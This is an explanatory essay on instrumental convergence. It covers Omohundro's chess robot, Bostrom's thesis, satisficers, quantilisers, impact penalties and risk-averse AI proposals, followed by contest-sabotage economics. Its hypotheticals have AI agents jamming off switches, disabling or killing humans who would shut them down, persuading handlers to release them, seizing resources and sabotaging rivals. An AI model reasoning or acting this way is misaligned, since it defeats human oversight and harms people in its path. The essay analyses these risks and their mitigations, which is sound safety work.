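# Do Simple Unbounded Goals Lead Agents to Harm or Manipulate Rivals?

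## The chess-playing robot and the idea of instrumental goals

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, such as survival and resources. In an early and much-discussed example, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot, though it sounds harmless, would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. Without that care, he said, it would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot would do these things because it had a goal and was good at pursuing it, even though no one had programmed them in.

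In this literature, an agent is anything that picks actions to bring something about, whether a person, a company or a program. Its final goal is what it wants for its own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants only because they help with something else. For example, someone saving up for a piano wants the money instrumentally and may want the music for its own sake. "Want" here means that the agent's choices favour an outcome, and doesn't imply any feeling.

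### How a chess goal leads to other goals

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk from 2008, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition applies whether the system uses a neural network, a theorem prover or something else. The chess-playing robot therefore has a goal, a model that predicts the result of each action, and a procedure that searches the available actions for the best one.

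To say what "best" means, Omohundro borrowed the utility function from economics: a rule that gives each outcome a number showing how much the agent wants it. Numbers become necessary once goals compete. A robot that plays both chess and checkers has to settle how much of one is worth giving up for the other, and since it rarely knows for sure what an action will bring, it also has to weigh outcomes by their odds. An expected-utility maximiser does both at once. For each action *a* it computes

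EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

For each possible action, the agent multiplies the utility U of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces an instrumental goal. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins over the next year. It will win 1,000 if it keeps running, but there is a one in ten chance that its owner will switch it off before the first game. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to win 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 games. Jamming the switch takes the time of five games, which leaves 995 wins, so the robot jams the switch. It protects itself because that wins more games, even though its utility function doesn't include survival.

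The result depends on the numbers, though. If the chance of shutdown is one in a thousand, leaving the switch alone is worth 999 games, and jamming it is not worth the time it takes. If the owner has an even chance of catching the robot in the act and scrapping it, jamming is worth just under 500 games, and the robot leaves the switch alone. The same goal produces docile or hostile conduct, depending on what the robot can do and how other people can respond.

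The other behaviours on Omohundro's list come from the same comparison. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains each in a single line, using "play good chess" as the goal: if more resources, more copies of the robot or better algorithms mean more or better chess, the robot should try to get them, and if a change of goal means less chess, it should resist the change. In the earlier *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. Money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to rob banks. It also has a reason to kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, because its utility function does not penalise murder.

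The exact wording of the goal matters a good deal. Omohundro's talk includes a robot with an internal register of games won. If its utility is the number in that register, the easiest plan is to increase the number directly without playing chess, but doing so would not increase its utility if that depended on games actually won in the world.

Omohundro argued that a real machine would maximise expected utility because choosing in any other way wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying for every leg and ending up no better off. A theorem that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann shows that an agent whose choices fit no utility function is open to losses of this kind. Omohundro expected that a machine able to redesign itself would find and repair such weaknesses before a competitor exploited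 them.

### Bostrom's general statement

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the list into a general thesis, which he named instrumental convergence. It holds that reaching certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom named five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. A companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent agent might care only about the digits of pi.

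Bostrom's version is more careful than Omohundro's 2008 version because it uses "likely" and "many", whereas Omohundro wrote of what the robot "will" do. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that willpower sometimes resists. For example, nobody has a drive to file a tax return, but filing one is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies because it avoids trouble that would interfere with most other plans.

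Bostrom also qualifies the thesis for agents with rivals. It is clearest for a superintelligent agent with no serious competitors. An agent among others of similar power may find that gathering more resources isn't worthwhile, and one that only suspects such others exist faces strategic considerations that, Bostrom wrote, "we do not currently fully comprehend". Rivals can even give an agent a reason to change its final goals, which it would otherwise protect. It might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody will make deals with it otherwise. In his talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a more hostile version, in which an agent adds a desire for revenge to its utility function, even when revenge harms its other goals, and shows this to its enemies to deter them.

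### Four ways a goal can lead to harm

Bostrom's five convergent goals do not include harming others. Whether an agent pursuing them harms other agents depends on the role those agents play in its plan, and that role varies across the well-known examples more than their shared conclusion suggests.

Harm can be a side effect. The standard case is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2003. A well-meaning team makes a mistake and builds a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. It would do the same to an empty planet. People suffer because they live on, and consist of, material that has another use. (The example's origin and moral are both in some dispute. The Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* traces it to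 a mailing-list post by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has since explained that the intended lesson was about a system whose internal workings settle on an arbitrary goal that nobody gave it.)

An agent can also harm someone because that person is in its way, as the roboticist at the plug is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, gave the simplest version of this case in an argument with the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun and others, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes his toy decision problem, in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some probability, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy includes pressing the button, even though the model contains no hatred or survival instinct.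 Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, and within the toy problem it is one, provided that pressing the button carries no penalty. With a penalty, the robot would no longer press the button if the probability of being switched off were small enough, just as the chess robot above ignored a one-in-a-thousand risk.

Manipulation is different because the agent needs the other party to keep acting. A robot trying to get someone's computer can steal it or persuade the owner to hand over the password. Omohundro's 2013 list of ways to get resources from others runs from trade through manipulation and theft to domination and murder. Bostrom's 2003 paper suggested that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, with only a text channel to the outside, might persuade its handlers to let it out. His evidence was Yudkowsky's "AI Box" experiment, in which a human played the machine,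 so it is some evidence of how persuadable the handlers are but little evidence of what a machine would choose.

Finally, the goal itself may require someone to lose. Two strong players can play good chess and draw, but the 2013 robot's goal is to win, which requires a loser. Yet hardly any of the harm in Omohundro's story falls on the opponents. The victims are the roboticist, the owners of the computers and the bank, who are harmed mostly because they are in the robot's way or have resources it can use. The robot even has some reason to protect its opponents, since only wins against good players count and it needs those players alive for future games.

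### Chess programs and people who show no such drives

Existing chess programs do none of this, and *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, argues that they never could. Programmers limit a chess program's search to the game of chess, and its goal has meaning only within that game. More computing power lets the program search more deeply through chess positions, but those positions don't include unplugged cables or banks. On this view, such a program by definition cannot step outside the game.

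That is right about chess engines, and it corrects anyone who reads Omohundro as warning about ordinary ones. But the post grants that a program whose tactics are not limited to the game can be expected to find the tactics Omohundro describes. It adds that nobody should be surprised if a military drone that can identify and kill combatants is taught chess and kills its opponent. The post treats this as begging the question, but it looks more like the point at issue, since Omohundro defined his systems from the start as ones that act in the world. Both sides agree about what a machine would do with a wide action set, meaning a wide range of things it can do in a given situation, but they disagree about whether such a machine can fairly be called a "chess robot". Software that operates a whole computer, with the game as one program among many, has a wide action set and so is the kind of system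 Omohundro described.

People are a harder counterexample, because they do act in the world. *AI prediction case study 5*, by Sotala, ÓhÉigeartaigh and a co-author, points out that humans are not expected-utility maximisers, seldom work at becoming more rational, and often reject powerful careers. The Puritan John Cotton thought learning and wit made a person fitter to serve Satan. If a machine could have human-like motives, then some machines should lack the drives too. One reader replied under the post that giving up some rationality for pleasure is no counterexample, because the theory predicts that agents will trade an instrumental good for a final one. That reply works for the drinker who sacrifices a clear head, but it seems weaker against the broader observation that most people with ambitions do not give up everything else to pursue them.

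The same post splits Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim, which the post treats as nearly certain, is that an AI with an innocent goal could develop these drives. The strong claim is that it very likely would, which requires further assumptions, including that an exploitable agent will become a maximiser. An agent that could in theory lose money for ever on circular preferences may in practice lose a little, notice, and stop. It may also decide that becoming a maximiser is worse than remaining exploitable, because a maximiser sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out, and an agent unsure of its own values could permanently lose some of them in the conversion. Bostrom similarly conceded that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker gains little by removing every inconsistency from its beliefs. The pressure to become a maximiser is strongest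 where competitors are looking for weaknesses to exploit, so the strong claim is more plausible for an agent with rivals than for one without.

### Counteracting the drives

The abstract of the original paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), defines the drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted," so Omohundro did not consider them inevitable. A few unusual goals, such as turning oneself off, do not produce them. For other goals, the 2013 version recommends building cooperative goals into the machines and subjecting them to laws and enforcement, modeled on the institutions that keep most human sociopaths from doing harm. A utility function that counts injury to others as a loss would make jamming the switch less attractive to the robot in itself, while enforcement would make jamming it less likely to succeed.

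Omohundro wrote in 2016 that he had seen no evidence that aligning goals with human values is extremely hard, but that simple proposals tend to create the same incentives in a more complicated form. Bostrom's pi calculator illustrates a weakness of enforcement. The machine cooperates with people as long as doing so yields the most digits. Once it expects more digits from destroying them, it immediately stops cooperating, even though its goal is the same.

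### What the example leaves open

Omohundro's chess robot shows less about how agents would treat rivals than its fame suggests. Its goal is to win "as many games as possible", and the argument would change if a thousand wins were enough, or if next year's wins counted for much less than today's. A robot that wants a high win count has no reason to mind a rival robot doing well in another city, but one that wants to be world champion does. The example also leaves open whether the robot can only move pieces, or can also set traps for its opponent or reach the computer that keeps the score. Omohundro lists trade and murder together as ways of getting resources but doesn't say when one is easier than the other, which must depend on how strong the owner is. It is also unclear how much of the argument could be proved for goals in general, rather than for one picked to make the point. Finally,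 the robot has exactly one goal because Omohundro gave it one, and the thought experiment provides no evidence about whether training would produce a machine like that.

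## What it means for a goal to be unbounded

Writers on AI risk often call dangerous goals "unbounded" or "open-ended", which can mean four different things. A goal may have no upper limit on utility, so that one more win always adds some and enough wins can push the total past any number. It may have no end date, so the agent still cares about games played a century from now. It may set no limit on effort, because the utility function subtracts nothing for the work or resources used. And it may set no limit on the means, as with Omohundro's bank-robbing chess robot.

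A goal can have some of these properties without the others. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build computers for the job. This goal has a ceiling, since one proof would finish the task, but the machine would still be dangerous because the goal doesn't limit how much effort it makes or what means it uses.

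### What interfering with an opponent is worth

Suppose a chess robot wins 99% of its games against a regular opponent, and its utility is the number of games it wins. By interfering once, for instance by corrupting the opponent's practice software, it could permanently raise its win rate to 99.9%. Interfering would add an average of 0.009 wins per game, so the total gain depends on how many games count toward its utility.

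| Games that count | Value of interfering, in wins | Worth a cost of 100 wins? |
|---|---|---|
| One game | 0.009 | No |
| Endless games, discount factor 0.99 | 0.9 | No |
| A million games, no discounting | 9,000 | Yes |

The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the agent values the next step relative to the present one. At 0.99, the second game counts for 0.99 of the first, the third for 0.99², and so on for ever. The gain is then

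0.009 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.009 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.9

If a robot has to give up 100 wins to interfere, perhaps because it misses games while preparing, only the robot with a million games ahead should interfere. Interfering breaks even at a little over 11,100 undiscounted games, or at a discount factor of about 0.99991.

The robot with a single game still has a small reason to interfere, because any method that sacrifices less than 0.009 of a win is worth using. A longer horizon justifies a larger sacrifice, even if the horizon is finite. The million-game goal has both an end date and a maximum of a million wins. Dividing its utility by a million would put every outcome between 0 and 1 without changing any of the robot's choices. The goal with no end date gives the robot much less reason to interfere than the million-game goal does, because discounting makes distant games count for almost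 nothing.

All of this assumes that the downsides of an action lower the robot's utility. They don't if they fall on the opponent or the robot's owner and the utility function doesn't include their welfare. A robot that plays one game and has no other use for its time or money would do anything to gain the extra 0.009.

The main theorems on power-seeking don't require an infinite goal. The philosopher Christian Tarsney assumes a finite set of outcomes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), so utilities can all lie between 0 and 1. Earlier results by Turner and colleagues, as Tarsney describes them, concern an agent that moves forever among a finite set of states and maximises a discounted sum of rewards. Since there are finitely many states, there is a largest reward, r, and the total can't exceed r / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The objection that no real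 goal is infinite therefore doesn't refute these theorems, though they may have other flaws.

### Settling for good enough

One proposed limit is to have the agent accept any option above a set threshold without looking for the best one. Herbert Simon called this satisficing. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Simon's account to AI agents. In that account, people and machines settle for good-enough solutions because they lack the information, computing power and time to find the best. A safety designer, however, wants an agent designed to settle even when it has plenty of all three.

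Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, described a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose threshold is an expected utility of nine. It is content once it is 90% sure it has built ten. An ordinary maximiser would keep building. A maximiser whose utility stopped rising at ten would stop building, but it might obsessively count its paperclips to make sure they were all there.

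Armstrong worried that a satisficer able to rewrite its own code could easily reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser takes the best option at every decision, which a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so becoming one never lowers expected utility. The rewrite may be the easier plan if it is simple and the direct route to the threshold is complicated.

BruceyB, a commenter under the post, described a case in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally the Satisficer, whose threshold is nine paperclips, enters a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse to get ten. As a satisficer she will take the nine, so before the toss she can expect only ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally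 rewrites herself before the toss.

The example depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy, she would plan to refuse the nine and leave her code alone, though Armstrong replied that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser in many situations. Another commenter asked why a satisficer that expects to meet its threshold anyway would change. Such an agent would have no need to change. Armstrong's inequality shows only that becoming a maximiser is an acceptable plan, and the agent would need another reason to choose it, such as a threshold that is hard to reach.

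A plainer weakness is that the definition doesn't say which acceptable option a satisficer takes. A chess robot with a threshold of 98% can meet it by playing honestly or by interfering, and nothing in the definition favours honest play. With a threshold of 99.5%, the robot can meet it only by interfering. A satisficer might also build a maximising machine to reach its threshold, and that machine could keep going after the threshold was met.

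### Utility that levels off

Several commenters thought Armstrong had put the limit in the wrong place. A satisficer that wants an *expected* nine paperclips will accept a one in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the average is ten. If utility itself stops rising at nine paperclips, the same gamble is worth almost nothing, and the agent makes nine. This agent still maximises expected utility, but its utility has a ceiling. It gains nothing from having more than nine paperclips, but it still gains from raising its probability of having at least nine from 99% to 99.9%.

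Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), propose a smoother ceiling as a defence against AI systems that turn out to have the wrong goals. Their running example gives an AI with wealth *w*, in dollars, the utility

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI's utility, u(w), always rises with its wealth, w, but never reaches 1, and after a few hundred dollars there is little left to gain. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe, and a 51% chance that people will honour a promise to pay it for cooperating. It will cooperate for about $394, the amount at which 0.51 × u(w) passes 0.5. An AI whose utility rose in proportion to its wealth would want more than half the universe, even if it trusted the promise completely.

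The deal works because an AI whose utility is near its ceiling cares about the probability of payment and very little about the amount. Thornley and MacAskill accept that, for the same reason, the deal fails when an AI is so sure of success that no promise of payment looks more reliable. If the AI's utility curve bends too sharply, it would also rather steal $10 with near-certainty than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

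Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train this preference into two Qwen and two Gemma language models. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained each model to match the answers a copy of itself gave with the description in its prompt. One test question gives the model a bank balance of $70,000 and a choice between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. The model loses its whole balance if the gamble fails, so the risk-averse answer is the gamble with the smaller prize.

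After training, the Gemma models chose about as cautiously as the prompted copies, while the Qwen models improved much less. But when the researchers changed the question format, the best-trained Qwen models gave the intended answer 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the original format. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution. Training also increased all four models' preference for immediate reward. The bets were all imaginary, so the results are weak evidence about what a model would do with a real chance to seize something.

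### Picking at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how unusual an agent's choices can be. Her quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, starts from a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as what a person might do in the same situation, weighted by likelihood. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* (the top 10% for a 0.1-quantiliser), and picks one at random according to the weights. At *q* = 1 the agent imitates the person, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the things a person might do.

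The guarantee follows from the definition. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes D(a) for the probability of an action in the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantiliser, and shows that

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by the harm each action does, then summing over actions, shows that the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, for any measure of harm that is never negative. For a 0.1-quantiliser, the limit is ten times. So if one in 10,000 of a human player's plans involves sabotage, a 0.1-quantiliser will choose sabotage at most one time in 1,000, however much it would help. A 0.001-quantiliser could choose it up to one time in ten, and a 0.0001-quantiliser could choose it every time.

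*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, and nobody has to inspect every apple. But quantilising needs a trusted distribution to pick from, and the paper leaves open where that would come from. A quantiliser that imitated people who often cheat would cheat more.

Taylor also showed that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. The bound weakens quickly when an agent makes a fresh choice at each step. Over ten steps with *q* = 0.1, a quantiliser can be up to ten billion times more likely than a human to take a particular sequence of actions, so the bound gives little protection against a harmful scheme that takes ten steps.

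A designer's instructions always leave something out, and Carey found that the guarantee is useful only if there is also an upper limit on how much good the missing part can do. Without that limit, the human examples might look fine on average because a few wonderful actions offset some terrible ones, and the quantiliser might keep the terrible ones and drop the rest.

In three small simulations, Carey's quantilisers beat agents that maximised the stated score, all of which found ways to game it. In a pinball game, for example, an agent could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. A quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation only in a task with a hopping robot, at *q* = 0.01. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one of the three where the guarantee applied.

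It is also unclear how to turn a modern AI system into a quantiliser. In a reply to a reader of the Forethought newsletter, a researcher who co-wrote the risk-aversion proposal called training one an open problem. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisation in its analysis, so the power-seeking theorems can still apply to an agent that picks something short of the best option.

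### Charging for effort and side effects

A designer can also subtract a penalty from the agent's utility for the effort it spends or the changes it makes. A one-off penalty equal to 100 wins would stop the chess robot from interfering in a single game or a discounted series, but not when a million games are at stake, so the penalty has to grow with the horizon. A penalty on effort can even encourage cheating, which is sometimes less work than playing well.

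Charges on change need a measure of change. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two. Relative reachability penalises an agent for reducing its ability to reach desirable states, so breaking a vase costs more than moving it. Attainable utility preservation penalises it for changing its own ability to pursue a set of other goals, on the theory that an action with large effects on many goals probably has large effects on whatever people care about too. The agent then maximises, roughly,

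reward − λ × change

where λ sets how strict the penalty is. *Calibrating Conservatism* replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts as the agent runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often the agent breaks the limits.

Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for changing what it can itself do, so it would fail to penalize wrecking a rival's computer if that left the agent's own options unchanged. In practice, getting rid of a rival often gives an agent more options, and then the penalty would apply.

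Impact measures estimate how much an agent changes its surroundings. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), they work mainly in simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of its surroundings, and it can't observe all of it in the open world.

Language models can be given a narrower penalty. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do one another favours outside the intended procedures, some of which harm a team that isn't present. Penalising such harm cut the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less. Automatic reports of errors caused by an agent's earlier edits seemed instead to help agents find safer ways of doing the favour.

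### Deadlines and short horizons

An agent that plans only for its current task has little reason to seek power that would be useful only later. *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies this reasoning to human override. If an agent's planning horizon is shorter than the time needed to achieve its goal, the agent never considers the chance that someone will intervene, so it has no reason to prevent intervention.

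Such an agent is also bad at long projects. To address this, *MONA* (2025) trains the agent on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves later prospects. The overseer then supplies the foresight, and the agent gets no extra reward for a long scheme whose purpose the overseer can't see. The agent may still exploit a flaw within a single step, and its long-range plans can only be as good as the overseer's judgement.

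A short horizon also weakens deterrence. Suppose the chess robot has a discount factor of 0.99 and can interfere for free, but the organisers are certain to find out and ban it after 500 games. Honest play is worth 99 discounted wins. Interfering is worth about 99.24, because the games lost to the ban are so heavily discounted, so the robot interferes. A robot that valued a million games equally would win about 500 of them by interfering and 990,000 by playing honestly, so it would not interfere. Far-sightedness therefore makes interference more valuable if the robot can avoid punishment, but much less valuable if it can't.

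An end date also doesn't limit what the agent does before then. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) points out that even an AI whose goal is to turn itself off, one of Omohundro's exceptions to the usual drives, may gather power if it can't otherwise do so. The paper proposes ensuring that any capability that would let the AI gather dangerous power lets it shut itself down first.

Training could also turn a goal that has an end into one that doesn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent whose designers want it to shut down, which makes steps towards shutdown useful. If the agent comes to treat those steps as rewarding in themselves, it may do best by staying on and taking them indefinitely.

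## When the rival's loss is part of the goal

Unlike making paperclips, winning at chess requires someone else to lose, but losing a game doesn't injure the loser. Whether the robot has a reason to do anything worse to its rival than beat it depends on how the rival's result enters the robot's utility function.

### Own score, relative score and rank

Suppose a robot and a rival solve separate sets of chess puzzles for points. If the robot does nothing beforehand, it will score 60 and the rival 70. It has time for one action before the contest. It can practise, which adds 5 points to its own score, distract the rival, which takes 15 points off the rival's score, or disable the rival, which reduces the rival's score to zero. The last three columns show how much each result is worth to robots with different goals.

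| Action | Result (robot–rival) | Own score | Own score minus rival's | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60–70 | 60 | −10 | 0 |
| Practise | 65–70 | 65 | −5 | 0 |
| Distract the rival | 60–55 | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| Disable the rival | 60–0 | 60 | 60 | 1 |

A robot that wants a high score practises, and it gains nothing from the rival's failure. A robot that wants the biggest possible lead disables the rival, and would have a reason to even if it were already ahead. A robot that wants first place only needs to finish ahead, so distracting the rival works as well as disabling it. If practice were enough to put this robot ahead, it would not need to interfere.

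When both contestants want the biggest lead, the contest is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain equals the other's loss. A contest for first place works the same way, because only one of them can have it. In either case, no deal can benefit both contestants unless they also care about something besides the result, such as the resources they use up competing.

Economists compared some of these goals long before anyone applied them to robots. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that paying workers by rank can produce the same efficient effort as paying them by output, provided the workers don't mind risk. But workers in that model choose only how hard to work. If they could also affect one another's output, the two pay schemes would no longer be equivalent.

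### Different readings of "maximise wins"

The goal "maximise wins" can be read in several ways, which give a robot different reasons to interfere. Suppose the robot has 100 games scheduled against one opponent and wins 60% of the time.

If the robot counts wins, it needs an opponent who keeps playing. It gets 60 wins if it leaves the opponent alone and 90 if it weakens the opponent enough to win 90% of the time. If it disables the opponent before the first game, it might get one win by forfeit and then nothing. The robot could do better by finding more people to beat, since 100 beginners who each agreed to play 100 games would give it nearly 10,000 wins. Omohundro's 2013 robot counts only wins against good players, which rules out the beginners, but it still has a reason to hinder good players in ways that don't damage their reputation.

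A robot that cares only about winning the next match has no use for its opponent afterwards. If the organisers award the match to whoever turns up, disabling the opponent raises the robot's chance of winning from 60% to 100%. If they would postpone the match instead, the robot does better to weaken the opponent enough to make it lose but not enough to make it withdraw.

A robot that wants never to lose can refuse to play. If the organisers count a refusal as a loss, the robot might play for draws, or it might again have a reason to disable its opponent. A robot that wants the highest percentage of wins can beat one beginner and then stop playing.

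A robot that cares about its total number of wins and one that cares only about the next match would probably make the same moves at the board, so an observer could not tell from their games which goal each one had.

### Why equal contestants sabotage each other

In economics, sabotage is effort spent on lowering a rival's performance rather than raising one's own. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, used the concept to explain why employers might narrow the pay gap between workers, even though this may disappoint the best ones. When pay depends on how workers compare with each other, a narrower gap reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm.

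Sabotage doesn't require hatred of the rival. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) distinguishes it from nastiness because a saboteur expects to benefit materially. In one of the paper's examples, the owner of the National Cash Register Company in the 1890s employed salesmen who followed rival salesmen from shop to shop and persuaded customers to cancel their orders. Male satin bowerbirds also sabotage rivals, by destroying the decorated structures that other males build to attract mates.

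In the standard model, each contestant chooses an amount of effort, *e*, and an amount of sabotage, *s*, and expects to receive

loser's prize + p × Δ − c(e, s)

where p is the contestant's probability of winning, Δ is the gap between the winner's prize and the loser's, and c is the cost of effort and sabotage together. More sabotage is worthwhile as long as it adds more to the expected prize than to the cost. The contestant therefore stops where

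Δ × (marginal gain in p) = marginal cost of sabotage

Take two equally good contestants and a prize gap of 10. Each unit of sabotage adds 0.5 to the saboteur's probability of winning, and its marginal cost is 5s, so sabotage becomes more expensive as a contestant does more of it. Then

10 × 0.5 = 5s, so s = 1

The rival makes the same calculation and also chooses s = 1. The two acts of sabotage cancel out, and each contestant still wins half the time.

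Both contestants are worse off than if neither had started sabotaging. Leaving effort aside, one unit of sabotage costs a total of 2.5. Each contestant could expect 5 more than the loser's prize if neither sabotaged, but can expect only 2.5 more when both do. If just one of them stopped, that contestant would be certain to lose and get only the loser's prize, while the other would be certain to win and keep 7.5 more than that. So two contestants who both want to stop still need a way to hold each other to it.

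With three or more contestants, a saboteur also has to choose a victim. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that saboteurs usually target the most able rival, because they gain nothing by hindering the others if they expect that rival to win anyway. Talented people may therefore stay out of a contest, or hold back in the early rounds to avoid taking the lead. If everyone except the last contestant wins a prize, however, it makes more sense to sabotage the weakest rival, since beating one person is enough.

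In theory, contestants should sabotage each other less when there are more of them. Extra effort improves a contestant's chances against everyone, but sabotaging one rival improves their chances against only that rival and also helps all the other contestants. There is little evidence on whether this happens. One laboratory experiment found that the number of contestants made no difference to sabotage, but sabotage in that experiment harmed every opponent at once, so the theory gave no reason to expect a difference.

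Sabotage is also most useful when a contest is close enough for it to change the result. In some British horse races, officials make the contest closer by having the better horses carry extra weight. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a study that found more interference between jockeys in those races.

### Sabotage in the laboratory

Saboteurs usually hide what they do, so much of the evidence comes from experiments and sport. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) ran a 30-round experiment with 336 students in groups of four. One student set the prizes, and the other three chose how much effort to make and how much to sabotage. Each unit of sabotage reduced each opponent's output by one unit. A computer added a random number between −60 and 60 to each output, and the student with the highest total won the larger prize.

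In this set-up, when all three students behave alike, one more unit of sabotage raises a student's probability of winning by 1/120. The expected gain is therefore Δ/120, where Δ is the prize gap. Sabotage costs s²/20, so its marginal cost is s/10. Setting the marginal cost equal to the expected gain gives s = Δ/12. With flat pay there is no prize gap, so the model predicts no sabotage.

| Prize gap | Predicted increase in sabotage over flat pay | Measured increase |
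|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 96 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 144 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 192 | 16 | 8.2 |

Sabotage rose at every step, but overall only about half as fast as the model predicts. In the basic version, students chose an average of 5.7 units of sabotage even under flat pay, where sabotaging cost them money and couldn't win them anything.

Engel and Simon (2025), in *Sabotaging competitors, both real and illusory*, looked more closely at sabotage without a prize. Participants in anonymous pairs each counted ones and zeros in a series of tables. Before starting, some could spend up to €1 to lengthen their partner's recorded time. Even when there was no bonus for being faster and neither person would learn the other's time, 23% paid to do so. The share was 32% when the two would see each other's times, and 56% when the faster one also won €2.50. It was 61% when participants competed for the bonus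 without knowing how hard their partner's tables were.

In a second study, where participants had to pass a quiz on the rules, the share was 27% with no bonus and no comparison, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain it. Engel and Simon suggest that some participants wanted to strike first, or that some people enjoy aggression, but their data don't show whether either explanation is right.

At the other extreme, 44% of participants did not sabotage even with the bonus at stake, which Engel and Simon attribute to moral norms. But abstaining may have cost them little. Saboteurs won the bonus 57.5% of the time and abstainers 40.6%, a difference worth about €0.42, which is roughly what saboteurs spent on sabotage on average.

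These results support the model's main prediction, that sabotage increases with the prize gap, but people clearly have motives other than the prize. An expected-utility maximiser that cared only about the prize would not pay for pointless sabotage, and would have no scruples about sabotage that was profitable.

### Sabotage in sport and at work

In 1995 Spain's top football league raised the reward for a win from two points to three and kept a draw at one, so a leading team that concedes an equaliser now loses two points instead of one. Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, compared seasons before and after the change, using sendings-off as a sign of illegal play. Sendings-off rose overall from 0.39 to 0.45 per match. Among teams that were ahead they almost doubled, from 0.07 to 0.13, while among teams that were behind they fell from 0.20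 to 0.16. This is what one would expect if teams were fouling to protect a more valuable lead.

The change was meant to encourage attacking football. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta used the same teams' behaviour in a competition with unchanged rewards as a control. They found that teams attacked more in the league but also sabotaged more, with no net effect on scoring.

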